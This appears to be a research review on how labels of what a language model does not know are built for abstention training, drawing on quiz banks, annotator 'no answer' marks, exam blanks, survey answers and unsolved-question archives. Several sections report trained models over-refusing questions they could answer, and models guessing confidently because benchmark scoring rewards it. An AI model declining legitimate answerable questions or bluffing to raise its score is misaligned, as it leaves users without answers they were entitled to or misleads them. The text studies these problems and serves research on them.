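Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. The chance that ten independent replies are all correct is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so the all-ten rule marks the question unknown about 97% of the time. The chance that all ten are wrong is $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million, so the one-in-ten rule almost always marks it known. The table gives the chance of a known label for other success rates.

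| Chance that a reply is correct | One reply | All ten correct | At least one of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | under 0.01% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | over 99.99% |

The one-in-ten rule is more likely than not to mark a question as known once the model's success rate on it passes 7%, and the all-ten rule once it passes 93%. Between these rates, the two rules will usually give a question opposite labels. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but Cheng and colleagues say they chose theirs for simplicity.

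The threshold also changes the class ratio. Yang and colleagues first balanced their training questions so that the model got half right and half wrong when answering without randomness. They then applied the one-in-ten rule to ten random replies to each question. They say the model was unlikely to know the answers to around 25% of the training questions, so the second step apparently moved half of the missed questions to the known side, leaving about one unknown question for every three known ones.

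Both papers also varied the threshold, and the trained models' behavior changed with it. With a stricter threshold, Yang and colleagues' model declined more of the questions it would have got wrong and more of those it would have got right. Cheng and colleagues found that their truthful rate rose with the threshold, but this is weak evidence on whether a stricter threshold is better, because the labels used to score refusals also depend on a threshold.

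A yes-or-no label discards the difference between three correct replies out of ten and nine. Yang and colleagues' best-scoring method preserves that difference by training on all ten replies, so the Gimli question appears three times with the right answer and seven times with a refusal. This raised the share of missed questions that the model declined from 47.7% to 67.7%, but also raised over-refusal from 9.9% to 15.9%. Cheng and colleagues combined the labels from ten thresholds and put the desired confidence in the prompt, which lets an operator make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

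*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each training question by how often the model answers it correctly. The model answers each question five times, each time after a different set of worked examples, and a question with $c$ correct replies gets a weight of $(c+1)/6$. Facts the model knows well therefore count most, and a marker for "I don't know" follows the answer only when all five replies are wrong. On HaluEval, a bank of general questions, a Llama model trained this way attached the marker to 11.4% of its correct answers, compared with 50.2% for a model trained with R-Tuning. Overall accuracy was about 30% for both. The methods differ in several respects, so the graded weights may explain only part of the difference. The unknown label still depends on a threshold, since a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing five wrong replies.

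### Guessing among four options

A multiple-choice question can be labeled known because the model guessed correctly. If a model guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions, answering each once, about 250 will be labeled known.

Repeated sampling filters out lucky guesses only if the guesses vary and the threshold is strict. If the model picks one of four options at random each time, a rule that requires all ten replies to be correct marks almost none of the 1,000 questions as known, while a rule that requires only one correct reply marks about 944. If the model always picks C, every reply is correct on the roughly 250 questions where C is the answer, so those questions count as known under either rule, however many replies the developer collects.

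Zhang and colleagues' MMLU results suggest that many of their labels reflect luck. They treated the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model couldn't decline. Before training, OpenLLaMA-3B got 21% of the test questions right, which is worse than random guessing, so its "known" labels probably reflect very little knowledge. After training on refusals, the model answered 5.8% of the questions and got 22% of those right.

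LLaMA-7B did slightly better than chance, at 26.8%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

For LLaMA-7B, this gives a $k$ of about 2.4%, which would make roughly nine in ten of its "known" labels lucky guesses. For LLaMA-13B, with an accuracy of 41.4%, nearly half would be lucky guesses. These estimates are rough because a model can often rule out an option without knowing the answer, and because they use accuracy on test questions rather than on the training questions.

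If lucky guesses cause a quarter of unknown questions to be labelled known, the mislabelling formula from the previous section applies with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.25$. A question that is certainly unknown gets a learned score of 75%. With a cutoff of 50%, the model declines a question only if its true chance of being unknown is above two thirds.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by how consistent the model's replies were, without grading them. They collected ten replies to each question and marked the half of the bank with the least consistent replies as unknown. This fixes the ratio of known to unknown questions at 1, however many the model can answer, and it treats a model that always picks C as certain of every answer. The method did better than answer-key labels at ranking right answers above wrong ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six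 on MMLU. A tendency to repeat the same guess could explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for one.

Answer options also make models less likely to refuse. After training on TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues' two best models declined just 2.6% and 9.5% of the MMLU questions that the original model had missed. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 from TriviaQA made the second model refuse multiple-choice questions far more often, but did much less to teach it which ones to refuse. It declined 79% of the questions the original had missed, up from 9.5%, but also 45% of those the original had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%.

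### What quiz setters choose

Every question in a quiz bank needs an answer for the key, so the banks leave out unsolved questions and those that rest on a false premise or omit a necessary detail. Questions also need to be easy to grade. Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from one of their test sets because these were hard to evaluate, and both of the main question banks they used have answers only a few words long. These banks therefore don't represent questions such as why a cake sank, which a person might ask a chatbot.

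Models trained on such banks can also refuse other kinds of questions. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to refuse declined at least 97% of the questions in three collections that included false premises and invented creatures. But every question tested was one a model should refuse, so a model that declined anything odd would have scored equally well.

Quiz setters also probably prefer well-worded questions about things people have heard of. This is an inference, supported by one comparison. Cheng and colleagues applied the all-ten rule to both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a bank of real Google searches. For the same Llama model, the rule labeled 45% of the trivia questions as known, but only 25% of the searches. Vaguer wording and less reliable grading in Natural Questions could account for some of that gap.

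Kalai and colleagues (2025), in the paper that OpenAI summarised in *Why language models hallucinate*, give another, theoretical reason to expect trouble with obscure facts. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Quiz setters have little reason to ask about people whose birthdays appear in only one document. Where the question itself reveals how famous its subject is, choosing famous subjects need not distort the boundary the model learns. But the model still needs some examples of obscure subjects, and a quiz bank may have hardly any.

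Public question banks can also leak into pretraining data. TriviaQA has been available since 2017, so a model may have been trained on its questions and answers. The model could then answer a question as TriviaQA words it but fail when a user asks for the same fact in other words. The label would reflect memorization of the question and overstate the model's knowledge of the subject.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. They calculated each question's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Known questions had the lower average perplexity in 13 of 15 combinations of bank and model. Leaked questions would have low perplexity, but so would questions the model had never seen in that form if they were about famous people. The largest gap, 33 against 462, was for OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, where the model did worse than chance.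 Memorised answers can't explain that gap, and a few strangely formatted questions may have dominated the average.

### Valid answers marked wrong

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a correct reply can fail an exact match because the answer key's list of accepted names is incomplete. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares automatic graders with one annotator's judgements of 500 replies. Exact match agreed with the annotator on 63% of replies from one question bank and 71% from another. ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, agreed on 82% and 84%, and a language model acting as judge agreed on 93% and 94%.

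The choice of grader has a large effect on the labels. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports that, on the science bank SciQ, exact match marked all five of the model's replies wrong for 40% of the questions, while the language-model judge did so for 14%. On the medical bank MedQA, the figures were 88% and 67%. The grader also affected the trained model. On HaluEval, the model attached "I don't know" to 25.4% of its correct answers when trained on exact-match labels, and to 11.4% when trained on the judge's labels.

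The founding papers used more forgiving checks than exact match. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reply contained the answer from the key, and cite earlier work in which this method agreed with human judgments about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% on Natural Questions. Even small error rates matter when a label depends on ten replies. If all ten must pass and the grader independently rejects 5% of correct replies, a question the model always gets right has only a 60% chance of passing. Under the one-in-ten rule, if the grader independently accepts 5% of wrong replies, a question the model always gets wrong has a 40% chance of being labeled known.

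Sampling more replies can't fix an error that affects all of them. If the model always gives a composer's birth name and the key lists only a stage name, all ten replies fail. The key can also be wrong. The key for one TriviaQA question lists as true that Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, but Yang and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for it. Their model denied it and was marked wrong. After training, the model declined to answer and added that there was no record of such a fear, which is a better answer than the key's.

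Graders can also misjudge what counts as a refusal. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a language model as its main grader and checks it with a fixed rule that counts any reply with "unknown" in its first sentence as an abstention. If a question asked who is buried under the Arc de Triomphe, that rule, applied literally, would count the correct answer, "the Unknown Soldier", as an abstention.

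### When the model changes

Cheng and colleagues tested how well labels carry over between models by training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the replies of two other models of similar size. The truthful rate fell from 74.8% to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and to 61.9% with Baichuan's. After training on Baichuan's labels, Llama declined about 81% of the questions that had been labeled known based on its own replies.

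The mismatch isn't the only cause, because the other two models' datasets also contained more unknown labels. As the previous section showed, a higher share of them makes a model more cautious even if the labels are right. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. A developer who reuses old labels for a better model would face both, since Cheng and colleagues found that larger Llama models had fewer questions marked unknown.

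Old labels are still somewhat useful because some questions are hard for most models. When Zhang and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-3.5, its answers usually varied more on those that the smaller models had missed. But a model can learn to refuse questions that look generally hard without learning where its own knowledge has gaps. Those gaps can also change during fine-tuning, because the model may forget some answers. Even fresh labels therefore describe the model as it was before training.

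### Exam scoring and the incentive to guess

Models scored this way have already been through many tests, and they rarely answer "I don't know". Cheng and colleagues searched the original Llama-2-7b-chat's replies for phrases such as "not sure" and found very few. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

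Suppose two models face 1,000 questions. Both know 600 of the answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model declines the other 400 questions, it scores 600. If the second guesses, it scores about 680 and ranks higher, although it gives about 320 wrong answers. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the second model would score about −280.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies on a scale, and an honest "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than an answer with invented details. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose that existing tests should tell the model how confident it must be before it answers, and set the penalty for a mistake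 to match, using the threshold formula from the first section. (For a target of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about the tests and adds a cause in training. People who compare replies often prefer the more confident one, so a reward based on their preferences favours confidence over accuracy. *I-CALM* (2026) adopts stated penalties but puts them in the prompt of a model already in use, so the benchmarks need not change. Abbott is less persuaded, responding to the explanation with "I don't buy it" in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*.

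The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only which behaviour earns the most points, not how far leaderboards influence what developers train. The link is clearer when the score is the training reward, as in the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out hedged answers and requests for clarification.

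Their formula can also be used to choose the labelling threshold. The all-ten rule labels a question as known more often than not once the model's success rate passes 93%, which is the right point to start answering if a mistake loses about 14 points. The one-in-ten rule does so at 7%, which suits a test where a mistake loses about 0.07 points. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues therefore trained their models for penalties that differ by a factor of nearly 200, on questions from the same quiz bank.

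## Refusals by experts and annotators as labels

The developers in the previous section chose their own thresholds and could change them. A person who declines to answer a question also applies a threshold, but it is usually unrecorded. Examples include an annotator who marks "no answer" after searching a document, a specialist who reports that the evidence is insufficient, and a student who leaves an exam item blank. How reliable these refusals are as "unknown" labels depends on why the person declined.

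### Marking "no answer"

Natural Questions, the set of Google searches that Cheng and colleagues relabelled, originally paired each question with a Wikipedia page. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built it from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed within a short time, and filtered out most of those that weren't questions. They kept a query only if a Wikipedia page was among its top five search results. About 50 annotators then worked through the questions, averaging 80 seconds on each.

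The annotator first sees the question alone and rejects it as bad if it is ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clearly false assumption or a request for an opinion. Otherwise, the annotator opens the page and selects the earliest paragraph, table or list that contains everything needed to infer the answer. If no single element does, the annotator marks "no answer", even if the information is scattered across the page. Annotators found an answer for 49% of the questions. The rest have an empty answer, whether the annotator rejected the question or marked "no answer".

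*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) did something similar in 11 languages but had people write the questions instead of taking them from search logs. The writers saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the snippet didn't answer. A snippet about apples might prompt someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then ran a Google search limited to Wikipedia in the question's language and took the top result. They removed tables, long lists and infoboxes from the articles. An annotator selected the passage that answered the question or marked that no single passage did.

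The share of questions with an answer was 76% in Arabic, 64% in Russian, 41% in Japanese and 24% in Kiswahili. Clark and colleagues attribute the imbalance to differences in how much each language's Wikipedia contains. The imbalance is not a problem if the articles stay attached and the labels mark questions that the articles don't answer. But if a developer discarded the articles and used the same labels to teach a chatbot the limits of its own knowledge, the odds that a question is labeled unknown would be ten times higher in Kiswahili than in Arabic. The chatbot could then learn to use the language as a shortcut, much as it could use topic in the astronomy and law example. A chatbot may well know less in Kiswahili, but Wikipedia's coverage is a poor measure of how much less.

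### Disagreement about whether an answer exists

Annotators often disagree about whether a page answers a question. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) found that pairs of annotators made the same decision 79% of the time on Natural Questions and 87% on TyDi QA. Annotators who marked questions at random, in the same proportions, would agree a little over half the time.

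Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 139 examples in which an annotator had found an answer and collected 24 more annotations for each. For 17 of the examples, more than 60% of the 25 annotators marked no answer. On another question, 13 annotators gave an answer and 12 didn't. Much of the disagreement was over answers that a panel of four experts called correct but debatable, meaning that one reasonable reader would be satisfied and another would want more.

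When annotators disagree about whether a question is answerable, its label depends heavily on how the developer combines their opinions. Training questions in Natural Questions have one annotation each, so a question that split 25 annotators 13 to 12 in favour of answering has a 48% chance of being labelled unanswerable. Test questions have five annotations each and count as answerable if at least two annotators found an answer. Under that rule, the same question has only about a 16% chance of being labelled unanswerable. A question is more likely to be labelled answerable than unanswerable once about 31% of annotators would give an answer under the test rule, compared with 50% under a single annotation. A model trained on the single-annotation labels therefore learns to abstain more than the test rewards.

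Kwiatkowski and colleagues partly compensated for this. In one system, they gave training examples with empty answers less weight, reasoning that "no answer" is less informative than the location of an answer. Another system did better when they left questions without answers out of its training data and applied a cutoff to its scores afterwards.

### What annotators had marked unanswerable

One remedy is to keep only the questions on which all annotators agree. Asai and Choi audited 800 of these, 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from five of the TyDi QA languages, to find out why nobody had answered them. They classified the English questions themselves and recruited a native speaker for each of the other languages. The auditors searched the whole web for answers, and they also searched in English for the non-English questions. Asai and Choi initially agreed on about 70% of the Natural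 Questions classifications, and on more than 90% after discussing the common confusions.

The table gives the percentage of questions with each cause.

| Cause | Natural Questions | Bengali | Japanese | Korean | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, page lacks the answer | 25 | 68 | 61 | 57 | 50 | 74 |
| Needs a longer explanation | 20 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Needs facts from several passages | 6 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 32 | 0 |
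| Ill-formed question | 38 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| False premise | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer on the page, but annotators missed it | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Number of questions audited | 450 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

(The published Telugu figures add up to 102%.)

The largest group in Natural Questions consists of queries such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", which contains the name of a record but no question about it. A typical factual question was when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The page about that season didn't give the date, but another website did. Another user asked for the difference between a Bernese mountain dog and a Swiss mountain dog, which no single paragraph explained. A reader would have to combine facts from several places to find out how many Indian states have an international border. The question of which Harry Potter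 film came out in 2008 has a false premise, because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009.

The most surprising errors are the missed answers, since every annotator had to overlook them. One question asked who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, and the answer, Vivica A. Fox, was on the film's page. Asai and Choi found these errors more common where annotators had to skim long documents. Pages in Natural Questions average 131 paragraphs, which is a lot to search in 80 seconds.

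Errors are probably more common where only one person checked. Clark and colleagues had experts review 200 Finnish and Russian examples from TyDi QA, and the experts found that 15% of the "no answer" marks were wrong. All the annotators had agreed on the 50 Russian questions in the audit, and they had missed the answer to two of them (4%). Most training questions in both datasets have only one annotation, so their error rate is likely to be closer to 15%.

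Requiring agreement also changes which questions remain. Annotators can see that a string of words isn't a question without reading the page, so all five are less likely to agree on a borderline answer than on a garbled query. Asai and Choi note that annotators rejected 14% of all Natural Questions as bad, which is just over a quarter of the unanswered ones. In the unanimous sample, 38% of the questions were ill-formed. The comparison is loose because different people made the two judgements, but keeping only unanimous refusals may overrepresent garbled queries.

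### Why the languages differ

Natural Questions has many ill-formed questions because it uses queries people typed into a search box. TyDi QA instead uses questions that people were asked to write, and native speakers checked samples of those questions for fluency.

The documents were the larger problem in TyDi QA. Natural Questions dropped any query without a Wikipedia page in the top five results, while TyDi QA searched only Wikipedia and took the first result, however poor. A Japanese question about the age at which the American football coach Vince Lombardi died came with an article about a voice actor who had played a character called Vincent, although Japanese Wikipedia has an article on Lombardi that gives the age as 57. About two thirds of the answers the auditors traced for Japanese and Bengali factual questions were on another Wikipedia page. For Natural Questions, about three quarters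 of the traced answers were outside Wikipedia.

Removing tables and infoboxes also made some questions unanswerable. The auditors traced answers to 23 of the Russian factual questions, and 10 of those answers were in a table or infobox that the researchers had removed from the page the search returned.

The remaining differences are harder to interpret. Asai and Choi don't explain why Russian had so many questions that needed several passages and Telugu had none. With samples of 50, each question accounts for two percentage points. A different person also classified the questions in each language, so the auditors' habits may explain some of the differences.

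### Which of these questions are unknown

None of the six causes means that nobody knows the answer. The closest cases are some Bengali and Telugu questions for which the auditors found nothing after a long search. For example, they could not find the name of the father of Abdus Sattar Khan, a Bangladeshi space researcher. His relatives presumably know the name, so it is missing from the web rather than unknown to everyone.

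The factual questions are good examples of unsupported questions for a model that must answer from a supplied page, but they make up only a quarter of the audited sample from Natural Questions. The questions that need a longer explanation or several passages are labeled "no answer" partly because the answer must come from one paragraph. A model that can write its own summary may be able to answer them from the page, and Asai and Choi recommend allowing models to write such summaries.

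Most of the labels are wrong or irrelevant for a chatbot that answers without a page, so training it to reply "I don't know" to all the audited questions would teach it the wrong response to most of them. The first three causes and the missed answers account for 59% of the audited Natural Questions, and those questions generally do have answers. The model might not know them, but the annotator's label isn't evidence of that. The chatbot should ask for clarification when a question is ill-formed and correct any false premise.

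A capable model can be more accurate than its labels. Asai and Choi tested a question-answering system on the audited questions from Natural Questions. It attempted only 7% of the ill-formed questions but about half of those whose answers the annotators had missed. Some of its answers to the latter were correct but were scored as errors.

### Exam questions left blank

Unlike an annotator with a document, who can point to the passage that lacks the answer, a test-taker who leaves a question blank gives no reason, but researchers can require an answer later. Baldiga (2012) did this in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* with 406 people, who each took a 20-question history test. The four-option questions came from practice papers for the SAT II, a set of American college admissions tests. A correct answer earned one point and a blank earned nothing. Some participants lost a quarter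 of a point for a wrong answer, while the others faced no penalty. Later in the session, Baldiga gave everyone the same questions again, required an answer to each and asked how sure they were of it.

The 102 participants who faced no penalty left one question blank in total. The other 304 faced a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers and skipped more often, although skipping could not improve their expected score. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, answering is worthwhile under this penalty when the chance of being right is above 20%, and a random guess among four options has a 25% chance.

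When Baldiga made these participants answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39.1% right, as they would if they knew about a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest at random. They overestimated their chance of being right on these questions, which men and women in each version of the test put at between 54% and 62% on average.

In the plain version of the test with a penalty, women left 3.7 questions blank on average and men left 2.0. Baldiga found no gender difference in confidence, and the gap in skipped questions remained after she controlled for whether people could answer them. Women were less willing to accept risky bets, but according to the published version (2014), this explains less than half of the gap.

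We can use these averages to estimate how well blanks would work as unknown labels. When women had to answer every question in the plain version, they got about 12 right and 8 wrong. If they would have answered 39.1% of their blanks correctly, they had skipped about 12% of the questions they could answer and 28% of those they couldn't. For men, the figures are about 6% and 17%. A blank is therefore some evidence that the person didn't know the answer, but people still answered most of the questions they would get wrong. If these rates held for every question, a model trained on the women's blanks would give a score of only 28% to a question they certainly couldn't answer, so it would never abstain with a cutoff of 50%.

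Test-takers also skipped fewer questions when they were told beforehand that the questions came from the SAT II and how colleges use the scores. They skipped 1.6 questions on average, compared with 2.9 for groups given the same questions and penalty without this framing. Baldiga assigned the framing to whole sessions rather than individuals, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. Among men who received the framing, those who knew little history skipped about as rarely as those who knew a lot, so their blanks revealed almost nothing about what they knew.

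Other studies find that the gender gap in skipping questions depends on the test. Iriberri and Rey Biel analysed about 10,000 maths tests in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*. Girls left more blanks than boys on the half of the questions that gave a point for a blank answer. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, a study of Turkish college admissions, found that women in the quantitative track skipped more than men, especially in maths and on difficult questions, but that the gap reversed in literature. It found no significant gap in the other tracks. Baldiga also cites a study of high school students in Jerusalem by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai, in which girls skipped more even when wrong answers carried no penalty and everyone was instructed to guess.

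If annotators are more cautious in some subjects than in others, the labels' error rates will also vary by subject, and the model can rank questions in the wrong order, as in the earlier astronomy example. The same can happen if a developer assigns maths questions to cautious annotators and literature questions to bold ones, even if each annotator behaves consistently.

### "Don't know" in surveys

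When political scientists ask people factual questions, such as which party controls a legislature, they must decide whether to offer "don't know" as an option. They have argued for years about whether people who choose it really don't know the answer. In a series of articles, including one with Belinda Davis in 2001, Jeffery Mondak argued that offering the option makes scores reflect personality as well as knowledge. Bold people guess and are sometimes right, while cautious people who know just as much say "don't know" and get no credit. Mondak recommended questions with fixed answer choices and no explicit "don't know". Baldiga cites an estimate by Mondak and Anderson that between 20% and 40% of the gender gap in measured political knowledge arises because men are more willing to give an uninformed answer.

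Two studies suggest that survey respondents who say "don't know" mostly don't know the answer. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2008) found little evidence of partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. Luskin and Bullock (2011) reached a similar conclusion from a randomised experiment in live interviews for two American survey programmes.

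The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mondak is concerned that some people guess and others don't, which distorts comparisons between groups even if people who answer "don't know" are withholding very little knowledge. Baldiga's participants, however, did withhold some knowledge. The most likely reason for the difference is the penalty for wrong answers, since survey respondents face none and so have less reason to hold back. Answer choices probably matter too, because a person who can rule out two options will beat chance without knowing the answer.

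*Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (Brown and Pope, 2021) supports the first explanation. Brown and Pope repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They again found no sign of hidden knowledge on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey, or on Google Surveys, but they did find it on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They attribute this to the workers' experience with attention checks and other quality controls, which has taught them to avoid mistakes.

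This matters because crowd workers write and label many datasets. A worker who fears losing pay for a wrong answer can decline to answer, so stricter penalties for errors may make answers more accurate but refusals less accurate. The effect could be smaller among trained annotators, such as those who worked on Natural Questions, but Brown and Pope didn't study them.

### Professional verdicts and other reasons to decline

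A professional panel's verdict of "insufficient evidence" should be a better label than a crowd worker's refusal, because several specialists have read the studies and agreed on a conclusion. The US Preventive Services Task Force, for example, reviews medical screening tests and issues an "I statement" when it judges the evidence too weak to weigh benefits against harms. This agreement comes closer to the consistency that De-Arteaga and colleagues required before treating a decision as a label.

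A medical panel's verdict of "unknown" applies only to a particular test, group of patients and standard of proof, and a large new trial can overturn it. A panel may find too little evidence for a national recommendation while a doctor still has good reason to advise one patient. Panels also choose which questions to review, presumably favouring those that doctors already dispute, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how often medical questions in general lack an answer. The best reply to a question with such a verdict is usually to report the verdict. A model trained to say only "I don't know" would withhold this useful information, even though it could have learned it.

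Individual professionals decline for reasons that have even less to do with ignorance, but their refusals would all look the same in a dataset. A vet who is asked over the phone how much prednisone to give a dog, and is told the dog's weight, may know the usual dose but refuse because she hasn't examined the animal and would be liable if something went wrong. A heart specialist may have a good idea what a rash is and still refer the patient to a dermatologist, because skin is outside his field. Another doctor might find the answer with ten more minutes but have other patients waiting.

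Besides asking other experts, a developer can tell some of these reasons apart by giving annotators more time or removing the penalty for mistakes. Baldiga's design also suggests recording the refusal and then asking for a private best guess. If the guesses on declined questions are right much more often than chance, caution accounts for some of the refusals. This check works only where an answer key exists, so it can't verify that a question is unsolved. A professional who worries about liability may also refuse to guess, even in private.

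Researchers can still only infer how much of this caution a model would absorb. The systems built on Natural Questions and TyDi QA learned from annotators' "no answer" marks, but those annotators were searching a page rather than relying on their own expertise. Baldiga and the survey researchers measured human refusals without training a model on them. Even labels free of caution would show which questions the person can answer, not which ones the model can, since a model trained on the right dictionary may easily answer a question that a musicologist cannot.

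## Archives of unanswered questions and of documents

A professional who declines a question has at least read it, but there may be no evidence that anyone read a question left unanswered on a website for years. Nobody may have known the answer, nobody may have found the question interesting, or the right person may never have seen it. Developers who take unsolved questions from such archives need some way to distinguish these cases.

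Unlike archives of unanswered questions, archives of documents usually provide the developer with the answer, because a person or program writes each question from a stored passage. The model then has to answer without the passage, so someone must decide which questions it should be expected to answer and which it should abstain from answering.

### From three million posts to 500

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about three million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and narrowed them down to 500, and they describe in detail how they chose them. They built the set to test what models can solve, but it is also an obvious source of "unknown" labels for abstention training.

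| Stage | Questions left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered questions collected | about 3,000,000 | 100% |
| After fixed rules | 33,916 | 1.13% |
| After screening by models | 7,685 | 0.26% |
| After human review | 500 | 0.02% |

The fixed rules select for age and popularity. A question must be at least two years old and have no answers, not even unaccepted ones. It must also have a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and net upvotes (5 to 75), and rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes.

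In the second stage, one model, typically GPT-4o, tries to answer each question. Another, such as o4-mini, then judges whether the question is clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimates the chance that the attempted answer is right and the chance that an expert could solve the question. It makes each judgement and estimate three times. A question passes if every yes-or-no judgement is favourable and the estimates average no more than 40% for the answer being right and 70% for an expert solving the question. This screening reduced the average estimated chance that GPT-4o's answer was right from 51% to 14%.

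Human reviewers then read the remaining questions alongside answers from three stronger models and removed duplicates, off-topic questions and near-trivial ones. For many sites, they simply took the questions with the most votes.

The rules on votes and views make the unsolved label more believable, because a question that many people have read and upvoted is less likely to have been overlooked. But the screening by models keeps a question only if the judge rates the attempted answer as doubtful, so it probably removes many questions that invite a convincing but false answer, which are the ones where a model most needs to abstain.

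Nie and colleagues' own tests suggest that this could matter. They asked models to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. With a simple prompt, o3-mini approved 97% of the correct answers, but six out of seven of the answers it approved were wrong. The screening used different prompts and criteria, so these figures don't measure how many good questions the screening lost.

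Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 500 questions may be unsolved because they got too little attention, and that a system that searches the web well might quickly resolve some of them. They also report that the set leans towards science and mathematics, and attribute this to both Stack Exchange's users and their own filters. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's website, lists 395 of the 500 under science, which includes mathematics, and 16 under culture and recreation. If a developer took unknown questions from this set and known ones from a trivia bank, the model could learn to treat mathematics as unknown and films as known, as with the astronomy and law questions in the earlier example.

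In June 2026, the website listed ten questions as solved by models, the same number that Nie and colleagues had reported in September 2025. Six of the ten were in mathematics. The true number could well be higher, because someone has to check each answer. In the paper, models' answers to 144 questions passed an automated check. Experts or the people who had asked the questions reviewed answers to 91 of these and accepted answers to ten. They may have reviewed more wrong answers than right ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong. On the website, GPT-5 has 88 answers that passed the automated check and none that a person has confirmed. All nine models listed are from 2025.

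### Why posts go unanswered

UQ's builders discarded nearly all of their original pool, and a developer who skipped that filtering would get a very different set of questions. In *Aren't Those Questions Interesting Enough?* (2013), Saha, Saha and Perry examined about 300,000 unanswered questions on Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, and concluded that most had gone unanswered because they were of little interest to users.

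The typical unanswered question had 83 views, compared with 228 for an answered one, and its author had a much lower reputation score on the site. Only 89 unanswered questions had a net vote above 10. Saha and colleagues also looked for subjects that had no experts on the site. They found 274 topic tags that appeared only on unanswered questions, but those tags covered just 378 questions.

They infer that the site had an expert on nearly every topic, and that a lack of expertise could therefore explain very few unanswered questions. This inference is too strong, because someone who can answer one question about a programming language can't necessarily answer all the others. Besides low interest, the age of the questions could explain why many had no answer. Almost 60% of the unanswered questions in their yearly figures were from 2012, and the data stop at the end of July that year, so many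 had had little time to collect views or answers. UQ's two-year rule would have removed at least 93% of the unanswered questions. Answers could also explain some of the difference in views, since a page with a good answer may keep attracting visitors from search engines.

A lack of answers is poor evidence that a question is unsolved, whether the cause was boredom or lack of time. It may also be hard to predict from the question's text. Saha and colleagues trained a simple classifier that found 91% of the unanswered questions, and 88% of those it flagged were unanswered. Their task was easier because the answered questions they used for comparison all had more than three answers, one of them accepted. The classifier relied on six facts about the question's views, votes and favourites and its author's record, none of which appears in the question itself. The features they measured in the text,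 such as its length or whether it contained code, were almost useless.

A language model trained on these labels would get only the text as input, so it would learn little about why most questions went unanswered. The little it did learn might be which topics don't interest programmers.

### What "open" means on the Erdős problems site

An archive curated by a specialist should have more reliable labels. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023, another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, launched a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved.

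Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, warn that "open" is a weak label there. It means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. This is similar to an annotator's "no answer" mark, except that the search covers the mathematical literature instead of one Wikipedia page.

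Feng and colleagues recount that in October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems marked open. The labels changed because the model had found old papers, without any new mathematics.

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, carried out a more systematic check that December. They ran Aletheia, a research system built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia checked its own work and identified 212 solutions as possibly correct, and mathematicians then graded those solutions. The table shows what happened to all 700 problems.

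| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
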